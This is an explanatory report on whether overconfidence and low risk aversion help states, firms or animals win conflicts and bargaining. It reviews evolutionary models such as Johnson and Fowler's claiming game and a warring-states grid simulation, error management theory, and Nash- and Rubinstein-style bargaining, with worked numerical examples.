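# Do overconfidence and low risk aversion win conflicts between rivals?

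## What boldness is and what counts as winning

In the study of conflict, overconfidence means overestimating one's strength or chance of winning. Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff. Both affect whether a state, a firm or an animal enters a contest, how hard it bargains and when it gives up. Writers on war have blamed overconfidence for disasters from the First World War to Vietnam, but some theorists argue that it can be an advantage. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents a model in which competitors who overrate themselves displace those who see themselves accurately, provided the prize is valuable enough compared with the losses from fighting for it.

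In this report, boldness means overconfidence, low risk aversion or both, where the difference does not matter. Boldness reduces hesitation, which is holding back from a contest or an escalation because of doubt or fear of loss. Overconfident rivals have less doubt because they overestimate their odds of winning, while rivals with low risk aversion are less afraid of losing at any given odds.

The question matters most for rivals who can change their own temperament. A government can choose bold commanders, and drugs or later technologies might let people alter their emotions directly. According to one argument, if boldness wins conflicts, a rival that becomes bolder will gain at the expense of one that doesn't. The second rival must then become bolder too or keep losing, even if both would rather have stayed as they were. Whether this argument holds depends first on what "boldness" and "wins"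 mean, since both words have several meanings.

### Kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three errors that need not occur together. Moore and Healy used the example of a ten-question quiz to distinguish them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she thinks she had the best score in the class when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, whatever the estimate is. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges are so narrow that fewer than half contain the right answer.

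A general can overestimate the army's firepower, rank the army above a better one, or be too sure that a campaign will last six weeks to pack winter clothing. Any one of these mistakes can occur without the others.

Overestimation and overplacement often run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others. The pattern tends to reverse on easy tasks, where people underestimate their performance but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about other people's, so a sensible estimate of either stays close to what they expected beforehand, and the estimate for others stays closer. Suppose a student expects everyone, including herself, to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very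 hard and everyone scores 2. She might guess 3 for herself, based on a rough sense of how badly it went, and 4 for the others, because her experience is a weaker guide to their scores. She has then overestimated her score and underestimated her rank, even though her reasoning was sound.

Winning a fight depends on strength relative to the enemy, so overplacement matters more than overestimation. Yet about 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found under the word "overconfidence" measured overestimation, and about 5% measured overplacement (a search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles). They also cite an experiment in which students estimated their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. The average estimate was 6%, although the true average, leaving ties aside, must be 50%. A general staff knows far more about its enemy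 than a student knows about another student's knowledge of botany, so the 6% figure should not be applied directly to war, but it is evidence against the idea that people overrate their chances in every hard contest.

Formal models tend to leave out this complication. Johnson and Fowler give each competitor a true capability, θ, which the competitor perceives as θ + *k*. A competitor is overconfident if *k* is above zero and judges itself correctly if *k* is zero. Each competitor also perceives the opponent's capability with some error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Competitors who overestimate themselves therefore also overplace themselves, on average. This is a reasonable simplification, but the link it assumes often doesn't appear in the quiz experiments.

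There is also some doubt about whether overconfidence is a lasting trait. If it varied with the task, a leader might be reckless about air power and timid at the negotiating table, and "the bolder rival" would not identify anyone in particular. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found that all three forms share a common core, which is stable over short and long periods and correlated with traits such as narcissism. They acknowledge that the correlations reported between single measures tend to be modest.

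### Positive illusions

Psychologists use the term "positive illusions" for a broader habit, the common tendency to overrate one's qualities, control over events and safety from harm. *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) collected the evidence for it. People rate their own driving above that of others, and they act as though they have more control over dice they throw themselves. In one study, students rated themselves as friendlier and warmer than observers rated them after watching them in a group. Taylor and Brown argued that these illusions help people to be happy, care for others and work productively, contrary to the dominant view in psychology that mental health requires accurate perception. They pointed out that moderately depressed people seemed to judge themselves and their control over events more even-handedly than others did.

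Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tried to replicate that last finding, that depressed people are more realistic, and could not. Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, had already criticized the wider argument. Taylor and Brown (1994) replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common the illusions are, which contained no claim about whether the illusions do any good.

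The largest collection of evidence favours a small benefit from inflated self-views. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) pooled 299 samples covering nearly 127,000 people. Those with inflated self-views reported being somewhat happier and less depressed. The correlation was a little under 0.2, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people. When others judged their well-being, the correlation was 0.12. Strangers rated them favourably, but people who had known them longer did not.

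Even this benefit may not come from illusion. In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) tested the rival explanations in five studies with 2,823 people. Most measures of adjustment were related to how favourable a person's self-view was, not to how far it exceeded their tested ability. The results also went against the popular idea that a slight exaggeration is best. *Neither an optimist nor a pessimist be* compared the financial expectations of 1,601 people in Britain with what happened to them over 18 years. Long-run well-being was 13.5% lower for those with the most optimistic expectations than for realists, and 21.8% lower for the most pessimistic.

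Probably little of this carries over to conflict, since a cheerful leader can still lose a war. Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, adds that many of the optimistic beliefs in these studies have no clear link to action. Someone who thinks a mugging is unlikely may avoid dark streets or walk down them, and their optimism resembles boldness only if they walk down them. Apparent benefits can also come from the way researchers choose their subjects. Hu, Zhao and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that very overconfident children held up better across a memory task than less confident ones. They traced the pattern to the selection of participants and to regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Data on wars are also open to selection effects, which are patterns produced by which cases enter the sample.

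### Risk aversion, and two leaders who both attack

A gamble with an even chance of 100 or nothing pays 50 on average. A person who is indifferent between this gamble and a sure 50 is risk-neutral, and one who prefers the sure 50 is risk-averse.

Economists measure risk aversion by finding the smaller, certain sum that a person values as much as the gamble. One standard model values each amount at its square root. The value of 100 is then 10, so an even chance of it is worth 5, the same as a sure 25, and this person would trade the gamble for anything above 25. Raising amounts to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5 describes a less averse person, who would want at least about 42, though both people judge the odds correctly.

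Three hypothetical leaders face the same decision. An attack brings 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while staying put brings a certain 10. The attack's true chance of success is one in five.

| Leader | Believed chance | Risk aversion | Sure sum as good as attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and cautious | 20% | strong (square root) | 4 | stays put |
| Overconfident | 60% | strong (square root) | 36 | attacks |
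| Accurate and risk-tolerant | 20% | weak (power 0.8) | 13 | attacks |

The overconfident leader and the risk-tolerant leader both fail four times in five. The overconfident one expects to win, while the risk-tolerant one knows that the attack will probably fail but thinks the prize is worth the attempt.

Different things would stop the two leaders. Good intelligence about the true odds would stop the overconfident leader, whose estimate of the attack's value would fall from 36 to 4, but not the risk-tolerant leader, who already knows the odds. If the offer rose to a sure 15, the risk-tolerant leader would stay at home, but the overconfident leader would turn down anything below 36.

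Unlike low risk aversion alone, overconfidence can lead someone to take a bet that returns less on average than the sure alternative. In this example, an attack returns 20 on average, twice the value of staying put, so over many such decisions both attackers would earn more than their cautious colleague if they survived the failures. If the true chance of success were one in twenty, the average would fall to 5. A leader who knew this and was even slightly risk-averse would take the sure 10. The overconfident leader, still believing the chance was 60%, would attack.

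Sometimes an overconfident person makes the same choice an accurate person would. Jefferson imagines a person who puts her chance of success at 40% when it is really 20%. If the prize is large enough and the harm from failing small enough, trying is the right choice even at 20%. On this view, the false belief mostly motivates her by making a reasonable gamble feel less risky.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulate warring states in *Fortune Favours the Bold* and distinguish overconfidence from risk-taking in much the same way. Their overconfident states attack only when they believe they will win, whereas risk-taking means attacking while knowing that the chance of winning is low. They suggest that overconfidence may be the better way to produce frequent attacks because it is simple, since a state overrates its strength by a fixed proportion and needs no elaborate calculation. This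 simplicity makes it more plausible that overconfidence evolved, but it matters less for a government with an intelligence service and a planning staff.

Overconfidence and low risk aversion can be impossible to tell apart from behaviour alone. Johnson and Fowler note that the competitors in their model neither seek nor avoid risk, yet act as if they were weighing a gamble and demanding a premium for taking it. A historian who knows that a leader attacked at poor odds, but not what the leader believed, cannot tell which of the two explains the attack.

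### What counts as winning

In the plainest sense, winning means taking the prize, whether that is territory, a market or a carcass. A harder test is whether a competitor gains more than it loses by fighting. In Johnson and Fowler's model, the prize is worth *r* and each side in a fight loses *c*. A competitor that claims the prize unopposed gains *r*, one that fights and wins gains *r* − *c*, and one that fights and is beaten loses *c*. If the prize is worth 10 and each side loses 12 by fighting, the victor takes the prize but ends up 2 worse off than if it had stayed away.

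The victor is also 10 better off than the loser, and that gap may matter more than the loss of 2 when rivals compete to outlast or outgrow one another. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman's simulation concerns winning in this third sense. Its overconfident states are expected to lose a larger share of their wars than accurate ones, and many overreach and are destroyed. But they also fight more often, and a few win a series of early victories and absorb their neighbours, so most of the states left at the end are overconfident. The simulation shows how overconfident states can come to predominate as a group, but it gives any one state much less reason to become bold, since many of the states that were destroyed were overconfident too.

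Simulated states compete only for territory, but real governments fight for political aims, which they can fail to achieve even when they take the ground. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman mention the United States in Iraq as a case of being sure of victory and underestimating the costs. The 2003 invasion took Baghdad in about three weeks, so the bold choice was very successful if judged by territory alone. Thousands of American soldiers and far more Iraqis died in the years of fighting that followed, well beyond what the war's planners had led the public to expect. A central stated aim was to rid Iraq of weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

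## Entering more contests: the evolutionary models

The simplest way boldness can help a rival is by leading it to enter contests that a more hesitant one would avoid. It will lose some of these, but it will win others because it was strong enough all along, and occasionally because the other side does not turn up. Johnson and Fowler built their model to isolate this effect. In the model, confidence affects only whether a competitor claims a prize. It does not make competitors fight better, and it does not frighten opponents, because they cannot see it.

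### The claiming game

Two competitors find a prize, and each decides whether to claim it without knowing what the other will do. If both claim it, they fight, and the stronger one wins. As before, *r* is the value of the prize and *c* is what each side loses by fighting.

| Who claims | Stronger competitor gets | Weaker competitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the stronger | *r* | 0 |
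| Only the weaker | 0 | *r* |
| Both | *r* − *c* | −*c* |

With perfect information there would be no fights, because the stronger competitor would claim the prize and the weaker one would not. But each competitor adds its bias, *k*, to its own strength and misjudges its rival's. In the basic model, its estimate of the rival's strength is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, *e*. A competitor claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. This decision doesn't depend on the value of the prize or the cost of a fight.

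Suppose a competitor of strength 10 meets a rival of strength 9 and misjudges the rival's strength by 3, so that the rival looks like either a 12 or a 6. A competitor that judges its own strength accurately claims the prize only if it sees a 6, so half the time it gives up a prize it could have won. An overconfident competitor with a bias of 3 thinks its own strength is 13 and claims in either case. The bias does harm against a rival of strength 15, who looks like a 12 or an 18. The accurate competitor stays away in both cases, but the overconfident one claims if it sees a 12, and is too weak to win the fight.

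The same pattern holds for any size of error, when the bias equals the error:

| True strength compared with the rival's | Accurate (*k* = 0) | Overconfident (*k* = *e*) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger by more than *e* | always claims | always claims |
| Stronger by less than *e* | claims half the time | always claims |
| Weaker by less than *e* | claims half the time | claims half the time |
| Weaker by between *e* and 2*e* | never claims | claims half the time |
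| Weaker by more than 2*e* | never claims | never claims |

So overconfidence adds some claims against slightly weaker rivals, which are worth making, and some against clearly stronger ones, which are mistakes. If the rival is equally overconfident, it claims half the time when it is slightly weaker and always when it is clearly stronger. Each worthwhile claim therefore brings *r* half the time and *r* − *c* the other half, an average of *r* − *c*/2, while each mistaken claim loses *c*. The two situations come up about equally often if errors are small compared with the usual differences in strength. Overconfidence is then beneficial if *r* − *c*/2 is greater than *c*, so the prize-to-cost ratio, *r*/*c*, must be above 3/2.

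With larger errors, overconfidence beats accuracy at lower ratios than this, because close matches are more common than lopsided ones. But the threshold stays at 3/2, because an underconfident competitor, with *k* = −*e*, is harder to displace. It never claims when it is weaker, and it claims half the time when it is stronger by up to 2*e*. An overconfident competitor makes extra claims both when it is stronger by up to 2*e*, for an average gain of *r* − *c*/2, and when it is weaker by up to 2*e*, for a loss of *c*. These two ranges are symmetric, so they are equally common whatever the size of the error.

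Above the threshold, the only stable outcome is a population in which everyone has a bias of exactly *e*. A competitor with *k* = *e* already claims whenever it is stronger, so any further bias only adds fights that it will lose.

At lower values of *r*/*c*, the result depends on who else is in the population. An overconfident newcomer meets little opposition from underconfident competitors, who never claim when they are weaker and often don't claim even when they are stronger. It gains *r* from each extra claim against a weaker rival. From each extra claim against a rival that is stronger by up to 2*e*, it takes the prize unopposed half the time and loses *c* half the time. The sum is 3*r*/2 − *c*/2, which is positive if *r*/*c* is above 1/3. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident competitors is stable.

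When *r*/*c* is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfidence is the better strategy against underconfident opponents but not against overconfident ones, so a mixture of overconfident and underconfident competitors is stable. The overconfident share is (3*r* − *c*)/(*r* + 2*c*), which is two thirds when the prize is worth the same as the cost of a fight and one fifth when it is worth half as much. An accurate population can also be stable in this range, but only if errors are small. Once the error exceeds about 1.34 standard deviations of the difference in strength, some biased competitor can always invade. A fifth equilibrium, at low ratios and moderate errors, mixes accurate competitors with very underconfident ones.

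Johnson and Fowler then replaced the fixed error with one drawn from a bell curve, which is more realistic, and ran 10,000 simulations with different prizes, costs and errors. The results were simpler and favoured overconfidence more. Overconfidence took over when the ratio of prize to cost was above about 0.7, so it could spread even when a fight cost each side somewhat more than the prize was worth. Underconfidence took over below that ratio, and accuracy survived only at the threshold. The threshold was about the same with three competitors, but fell to 0.6 if winners' costs were 80% of losers' costs, and to 0.45 if they were 20%. Greater uncertainty about rivals strengthened whichever bias the ratio favoured. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect the most extreme overconfidence in contests with unfamiliar enemies or new technologies, provided the prize is large enough.

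The Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animal fighting, has only two extreme types. Hawks always fight for a prize, and Doves retreat if attacked. If the prize outweighs the harm from injury, Hawks take over. Otherwise the two types coexist, which helps to explain why animals with dangerous horns or teeth seldom kill each other. In the claiming game, a Hawk is a competitor with infinite confidence and a Dove is one with none. A moderately overconfident competitor can invade any population of Hawks, Doves or both. It takes prizes that a Dove would leave, but it is cautious enough to avoid fights with much stronger rivals, which a Hawk would enter and lose.

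Success against a rival does not necessarily make the pair better off overall. The table below applies Johnson and Fowler's formulas to a prize of 2, a fighting cost of 1, normally distributed strengths and a fixed error of one standard deviation.

| Average payoff to | Against an accurate rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate competitor | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident competitor | 0.85 | 0.52 |

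In this example, overconfidence raises a rival's payoff by about 0.19 whether or not the other rival is overconfident, but two overconfident rivals each get less than two accurate ones. The accurate pair leave the prize unclaimed 17% of the time and fight over it 17% of the time. The overconfident pair never leave it unclaimed, but they fight 48% of the time and lose more from these fights than they gain by claiming prizes that would otherwise have gone to waste.

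### Warring states on a grid

The claiming game ends after one decision, so a victory brings no advantage in the next contest. In the simulation by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, however, gains accumulate. At the start, 50 states share a grid of 30 by 30 provinces. Each state has resources and a confidence factor, and it multiplies the two when it judges its chances. A state with a factor of 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. States see their neighbours' resources correctly, and the starting factors have a median of 1, so the population begins with no overall bias.

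In each round, every state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces. It estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour and attacks the one it thinks it is most likely to beat, if that chance is above a threshold, normally 0.5. A state fighting several wars must divide its resources among them. The odds of each war depend on the states' true resources rather than their imagined ones, and the winner takes one province from the loser. Provinces that are cut off from their capital become independent states and keep the old state's confidence factor.

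Across 200 runs, most of which ended with a single state in control of the map, the typical survivor was overconfident. The researchers also tried 162 combinations of settings, varying the size and edges of the map, the number of states, how strongly resources determined who won wars, and how widely confidence varied at the start. The median confidence factor at the end was always above 1, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09 and averaging 1.6. Moderate overconfidence therefore prevailed, and states with extreme levels did badly. In all these combinations, the only loss from a war was the province that the loser gave up.

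One of the three reasons Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman give for the result is what they call the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars, much as a gambler might buy more tickets, and each early win adds resources that make the next one more likely. A cautious state starts few wars, but its neighbours can still attack it. Those that do are usually stronger, so the cautious state is likely to lose many of the wars it fights.

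Attackers also help each other without meaning to. A weak state tends to be the best target for several neighbours at once, and it then has to split its defences. The states don't account for this, so an attack on a weak neighbour often has a better chance of success than the attacker calculates. Overconfident states attack more often and benefit more often from these accidental alliances.

The remaining reason is the attack threshold. If states attack only when they put their chance of winning above 70%, an accurate state will pass up a war that it has a 60% chance of winning, while an overconfident state that mistakes 60% for 75% will attack and probably win. A threshold of 30% has the opposite effect. An accurate state will attack with a 40% chance of winning and probably lose, while an underconfident state that mistakes 40% for 25% will not attack. Underconfident states did best when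 the threshold was below 50%, and overconfident states did even better than before when it was above 50%. The researchers think the high threshold is more realistic because states are usually reluctant to attack without a clear advantage in power.

Losses from fighting limit the result here too. In further runs, each side lost resources in proportion to what its enemy committed to the war. The survivors' confidence fell as these losses increased, and overconfident states prevailed only while the losses were fairly low.

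The most serious omission is defensive alliances. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman acknowledge that alliances would protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence, but point out that they require treaties, credible promises and some way to stop members leaving the fighting to others, while joint attacks on a weak state do not. These obstacles are real, but states have often overcome them when the threat was great enough, as they did against Germany in the Second World War. The state with the most conquests is the most likely to provoke such an alliance, so leaving alliances out favours the states that do best in the simulation.

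The simulated states cannot learn either. The researchers argue that learning would only speed up the process, because states would copy their most successful neighbours. This is plausible for imitation, but a state could also learn by losing two wars and concluding that it was weaker than it had thought. Overconfidence might then fade before it had time to spread.

The researchers cite the European conquests in Africa and India as historical parallels, where early footholds made later gains easier. They do not claim that overconfidence still benefits states. They suggest that international intervention, low tolerance for casualties and determined nationalist resistance have made modern wars more expensive.

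### Whether the false belief is needed

The effect of the attack threshold points to a weakness in both models. Overconfidence helps when the rule for deciding whether to fight is too cautious, because it offsets that caution. A better rule might give the same benefit without any false belief.

The rule in the claiming game is crude, since a competitor that thinks itself slightly weaker will not claim even if the prize is enormous and it would lose almost nothing by fighting. *Evolution: Selection for Positive Illusions* (van Veelen and Nowak, 2011), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature* as the model, described two ways to arrive at the winning behaviour. A competitor can overestimate its strength and fight only when it thinks it is stronger. Or it can judge its strength correctly, weigh the prize against what it would lose by fighting, and sometimes fight opponents that seem slightly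 stronger. Van Veelen and Nowak left it to later research to find out which describes people better.

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) used a similar distinction as a criticism, separating cognitive biases, which distort what an animal or person believes, from outcome biases, which are departures from the best behaviour. An outcome bias is harmful by definition, but a cognitive bias can be part of a mechanism that produces the best behaviour. They argued that explanations based on the benefits of overestimating one's chances in conflict were still lacking in crucial respects.

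The claiming game shows why the distinction matters. When a rival seems stronger than an accurate competitor by less than *e*, either the rival is really slightly weaker and the competitor has overestimated it, or the rival is clearly stronger and the competitor has underestimated it. If errors are small, the two cases are about equally likely. Against an overconfident rival, a claim is worth *r* − *c*/2 on average in the first case and −*c* in the second. The overall average is *r*/2 − 3*c*/4, which is above zero if *r*/*c* is greater than 3/2, the threshold at which overconfidence takes over. An accurate competitor that calculated this average and had no aversion to risk would make the same claims as an overconfident one that followed the crude rule.

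Johnson and Fowler make a similar calculation in their supplement but arrive at *r*/4 − 3*c*/4, because they treat every contested claim in this situation as a defeat. In fact, the claimant is the stronger side in one case out of three. By their formula, an accurate competitor would have to be risk-seeking to behave like the overconfident one when *r*/*c* is between 3/2 and 3, but by the corrected formula it only needs to be risk-neutral.

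Risk aversion does make a difference, however. With a prize of 2 and a fighting cost of 1, the claim offers a one-in-four chance of gaining 2, a one-in-four chance of gaining 1, and an even chance of losing 1, for an average gain of 0.25. A risk-averse competitor could understand these odds perfectly and still refuse, and over many such contests it would fall behind both the overconfident competitor and the accurate one that accepted the gamble. Overconfidence and low risk aversion can thus have the same effect on whether a competitor enters a contest.

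Other traits can also cancel out the effects of overconfidence and low risk aversion. In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza argue that overconfidence evolved together with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In their account, overconfidence prompts people to act and loss aversion holds them back. If so, someone who overrates their chances may still enter no more contests than someone who judges their chances accurately but is less loss-averse.

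An overconfident competitor and an accurate one with little fear of risk behave differently when circumstances change. If the prize in the example fell from 2 to 0.5, the same claim would lose 0.5 on average. The accurate competitor would notice and stop. The overconfident one, whose rule does not depend on the prize, would continue until repeated losses or natural selection reduced its bias.

#### The cost of working it out

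The main defence of bias comes from error management theory, which Haselton and Nettle applied to a wide range of human judgments in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). The theory concerns decisions under uncertainty where one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. If that difference lasted over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less serious mistake. Smoke alarm makers follow the same principle. They accept that burnt toast will sometimes set off the alarm, because an alarm that stayed silent during a fire would be far worse.

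The theory predicts optimism only where missing an opportunity does more harm than a failed attempt, and fear where the opposite is true. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) cites a model in which animals that overestimate the danger from predators survive better than those that judge it accurately. It also cites the political psychologist Philip Tetlock's argument that a state does better to exaggerate other states' aggressive intentions, and arm itself, than to assume that they are harmless. A state could overrate both its own strength and its rival's hostility, and each error would make it more likely to fight.

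Johnson, Blumstein, Fowler and Haselton, writing in the same journal issue as Marshall and colleagues, accept that an animal with accurate estimates of costs and probabilities could manage its errors without any false belief. But such estimates are hard to get, and combining them takes effort and can introduce new mistakes. A bias may be faster or require less work from the brain. It may also have been easier to evolve, since natural selection makes small changes to existing mechanisms and cannot go through a worse design to get to a better one. They find the claiming game attractive because its biased competitors make equally good decisions with much less information.

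This is a reasonable account of how overconfidence could have evolved, but the article only proposes these advantages and does not measure them. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, had already complained that the theory's notion of bias was vague, so the supposed false beliefs might be only patterns of behaviour. The smoke alarm example gives them some support, because an alarm goes off at a low concentration of smoke without holding an exaggerated belief about the chance of a fire. In their own model, as Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues summarize it, false beliefs can be useful when something prevents an animal from adjusting its beliefs properly to the evidence. Jefferson adds that the theory is hard to reconcile with the existing data on unrealistic optimism, and that some of the evidence goes against it.

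Marshall and colleagues make the stronger case in this exchange for rivals who can choose their temperament. A government with an intelligence service can weigh a prize against the cost of fighting for it, and it would struggle to choose the right amount of overconfidence. In the claiming game, the best bias depends on the size of the errors and on the prize-to-cost ratio. Natural selection can find that level by trial and error over many generations, but a government would have to work it out, and would need much of the information that the bias is supposed to make unnecessary. With that information, it could decide directly whether to claim the prize and keep its beliefs accurate.

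Johnson and Fowler are still persuasive about the danger of holding back. A rival that fights only when it is probably the stronger side gives up prizes that are worth the risk, and a bolder rival will take them. This could easily happen to a government whose officials suffer more for a failed attack than for a missed opportunity. But the danger is a reason to weigh the stakes and tolerate more risk, and neither requires overestimating one's own strength.

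### When competitors can exaggerate

The claiming game also assumes that nobody can bluff. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. Each player has a true strength, to which it adds one amount when judging itself (its overconfidence) and another when displaying itself to others (its bluff). It claims a prize if its perceived strength exceeds its rival's displayed strength. Players are linked in a network and tend to copy the overconfidence and bluffing of neighbours who earn more.

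When players could only copy each other, those who bluffed little disappeared first. After that, the more overconfident players did better, and both bluffing and overconfidence settled at a high level. Bluffing helps immediately because players believe each other's displays, so it drives rivals away. Once everyone exaggerates, a player that judges its own strength accurately will think itself weaker than rivals who are its equals. A player that overestimates its own strength by as much as those rivals exaggerate theirs will judge correctly that they are equals. Here too, overconfidence succeeds by correcting for another error, in this case players' gullibility about each other's displays.

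The researchers then added a penalty for losing a fight. The loser could be exposed, and its overconfidence and bluffing then both dropped to the lowest level in the population. They also varied how ready all players were to fight. Greater readiness made fights and exposure more frequent, and both overconfidence and bluffing fell. When losers were always exposed and readiness to fight was highest, overconfidence almost died out on networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours. Bluffing was harder to suppress, particularly among players with many neighbours.

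The prize-to-cost ratio, which is decisive in Johnson and Fowler's game, had little effect on overconfidence in this one. How often fights revealed the players' true strength mattered much more. The penalty fell mainly on weak players, who lost most of their fights. The strongest players kept the highest levels of both overconfidence and bluffing, because they could often take a prize without a fight and usually won when they had to fight.

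## Bargaining against a more cautious rival

In the claiming game, two rivals who both want a prize have to fight for it. Most real rivals can talk first and agree to divide it. But talks can fail, and the side that fears failure more will usually accept less to prevent it. A bold rival might therefore gain from its opponent's caution without fighting.

### The price of fearing a breakdown

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational people would divide something if each knew exactly what the other wanted. His answer, described in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), was that they should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains in utility, compared with what each would have if they failed to agree. Utility is the value a person puts on an outcome. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: no other division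 is better for both people, people in identical positions get the same, the units used to measure utility do not affect the result, and neither does removing options the two would not have chosen.

Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and both get nothing if the talks fail. One side is risk-neutral, so its utility from a share of *x* is *x*. The other is risk-averse, and its utility from the remainder is √(100 − *x*). The product of the two utilities is *x*√(100 − *x*).

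| Risk-neutral side's share | Cautious side's share | Product of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 354 |
| 60 | 40 | 379 |
| 67 | 33 | 385 |
| 75 | 25 | 375 |
| 90 | 10 | 285 |

The product is greatest where its slope is zero, at 2(100 − *x*) = *x*, so the risk-neutral side gets two thirds. If the cautious side were less risk-averse, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would get 44. If both sides had an exponent of 0.5, they would split the prize equally, because the split depends only on the difference in their risk aversion.

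The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had published a rule in 1930 that leads to the same division and shows more clearly why the cautious side gets less. Each side works out the largest risk of breakdown it would accept to get its own proposal instead of the other's, and the side that would accept less risk makes the next concession. If the risk-neutral side demands 60 and the cautious side proposes 50 each, the risk-neutral side would accept a risk of up to 17% to get 60 instead of 50. The cautious side would accept no more than 11% to get 50 instead of 40, because this raises its utility only from 6.3 to 7.1, so it concedes.

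Nash did not model the talks themselves. In the alternating-offers model, which Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1982, the two sides take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's offer. In one version, each refusal carries a fixed chance that the talks will break down for good. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and refusing. With a 10% chance of breakdown, the risk-neutral side in the example gets 70 if it makes the first offer and 63 if the cautious side does. With a 1% chance, it gets 67.0 or 66.3. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome approaches Nash's division as the chance of breakdown approaches zero.

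In Rubinstein's original version, the talks cannot break down, but both sides value a deal less the later it comes, and the more patient side does better. If offers follow each other quickly and one side discounts the future at twice the other's rate, it gets a third of the prize. A government that needs a deal before an election may therefore do badly because it is impatient, even if it is not afraid.

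Overconfidence also affects the division by changing what a side expects to get if the talks fail. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral and each would really get 20 without an agreement. They then split the prize equally, 50 each. If one side is convinced that it would get 40 without an agreement, and the other knows this, Nash's rule gives the overconfident side 60. But if it expects 85, no division can satisfy both sides, so the talks fail and it gets 20 instead of 50. Many theorists explain war as this kind of bargaining failure.

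### A larger share of fewer agreements

In the standard models, rivals who know each other's preferences always reach agreement, so low risk aversion has no downside. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), it has a downside because talks can fail. Each side chooses how tough to be. If they agree, each side's share of the prize is its own toughness divided by their combined toughness. The chance that talks fail is their combined toughness divided by 12. Two risk-neutral sides each choose a toughness of 3, so they split the prize equally when they agree, but talks fail half the time.

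Rasmusen then paired a very risk-averse side with an almost risk-neutral one. The cautious side chose a toughness of 1.64 and its rival chose 2.79, which gives the cautious side 37% of the prize. (The paper prints 23%, but this does not match its toughness figures.) The cautious side's restraint also cut the chance of breakdown from 50% to 37%. The table below shows what each side would get on average from a prize of 100, calculated from Rasmusen's figures and counting a breakdown as zero.

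| Average amount for | Against an almost risk-neutral rival | Against a very risk-averse rival |
|---|---|---|
| Almost risk-neutral side | 25 | 40 |
| Very risk-averse side | 23 | 41 |

Boldness helps only slightly here, and against a very cautious rival it doesn't help at all. The bold side takes 63% of the prize whenever the two agree, but a cautious side in its place would do slightly better on average with half, because it would reach agreement much more often. Boldness lowers the rival's average payoff far more than it changes the bold side's own. A very cautious bargainer gets 41 on average against a rival like itself, but only 23 against a bold one. This matters if the two are also competing to outgrow each other.

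### When caution helps

So far the only risk has been that talks might fail. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave one side worse off than no agreement would. They found that risk aversion can then be an advantage, because a cautious side needs better terms before it will accept the risk.

A disarmament deal could be an example. Suppose a state's security is worth 25 if the talks fail. If the deal holds, the state keeps this security and receives a payment from its neighbour, which gains 30 minus the payment. There is a one-in-five chance that the deal collapses after the state has disarmed, in which case the state is left with nothing and the neighbour gains nothing. A risk-neutral state would accept any payment above about 6, and would receive 18 under Nash's rule. A risk-averse state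 that values outcomes at their square root would need at least 14, and would receive 22 under the same rule.

Caution gets the state better terms in this example, but it would also rule out some deals. If the neighbour gained only 10 from disarmament, the cautious state could not reach a deal with it, though a risk-neutral state still could.

Some models give different results even when agreements are safe. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studied a war of attrition in which both sides demand more than half and each must decide how long to wait before conceding. As expected, more risk-averse people concede earlier. But if the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, an increase in one population's risk aversion makes the other worse off. A more risk-averse bargainer will keep waiting only if the other side is likely to give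 way soon, so in equilibrium the other side has to concede faster. Osborne also found that less risk-averse bargainers could gain by pretending to be more risk-averse.

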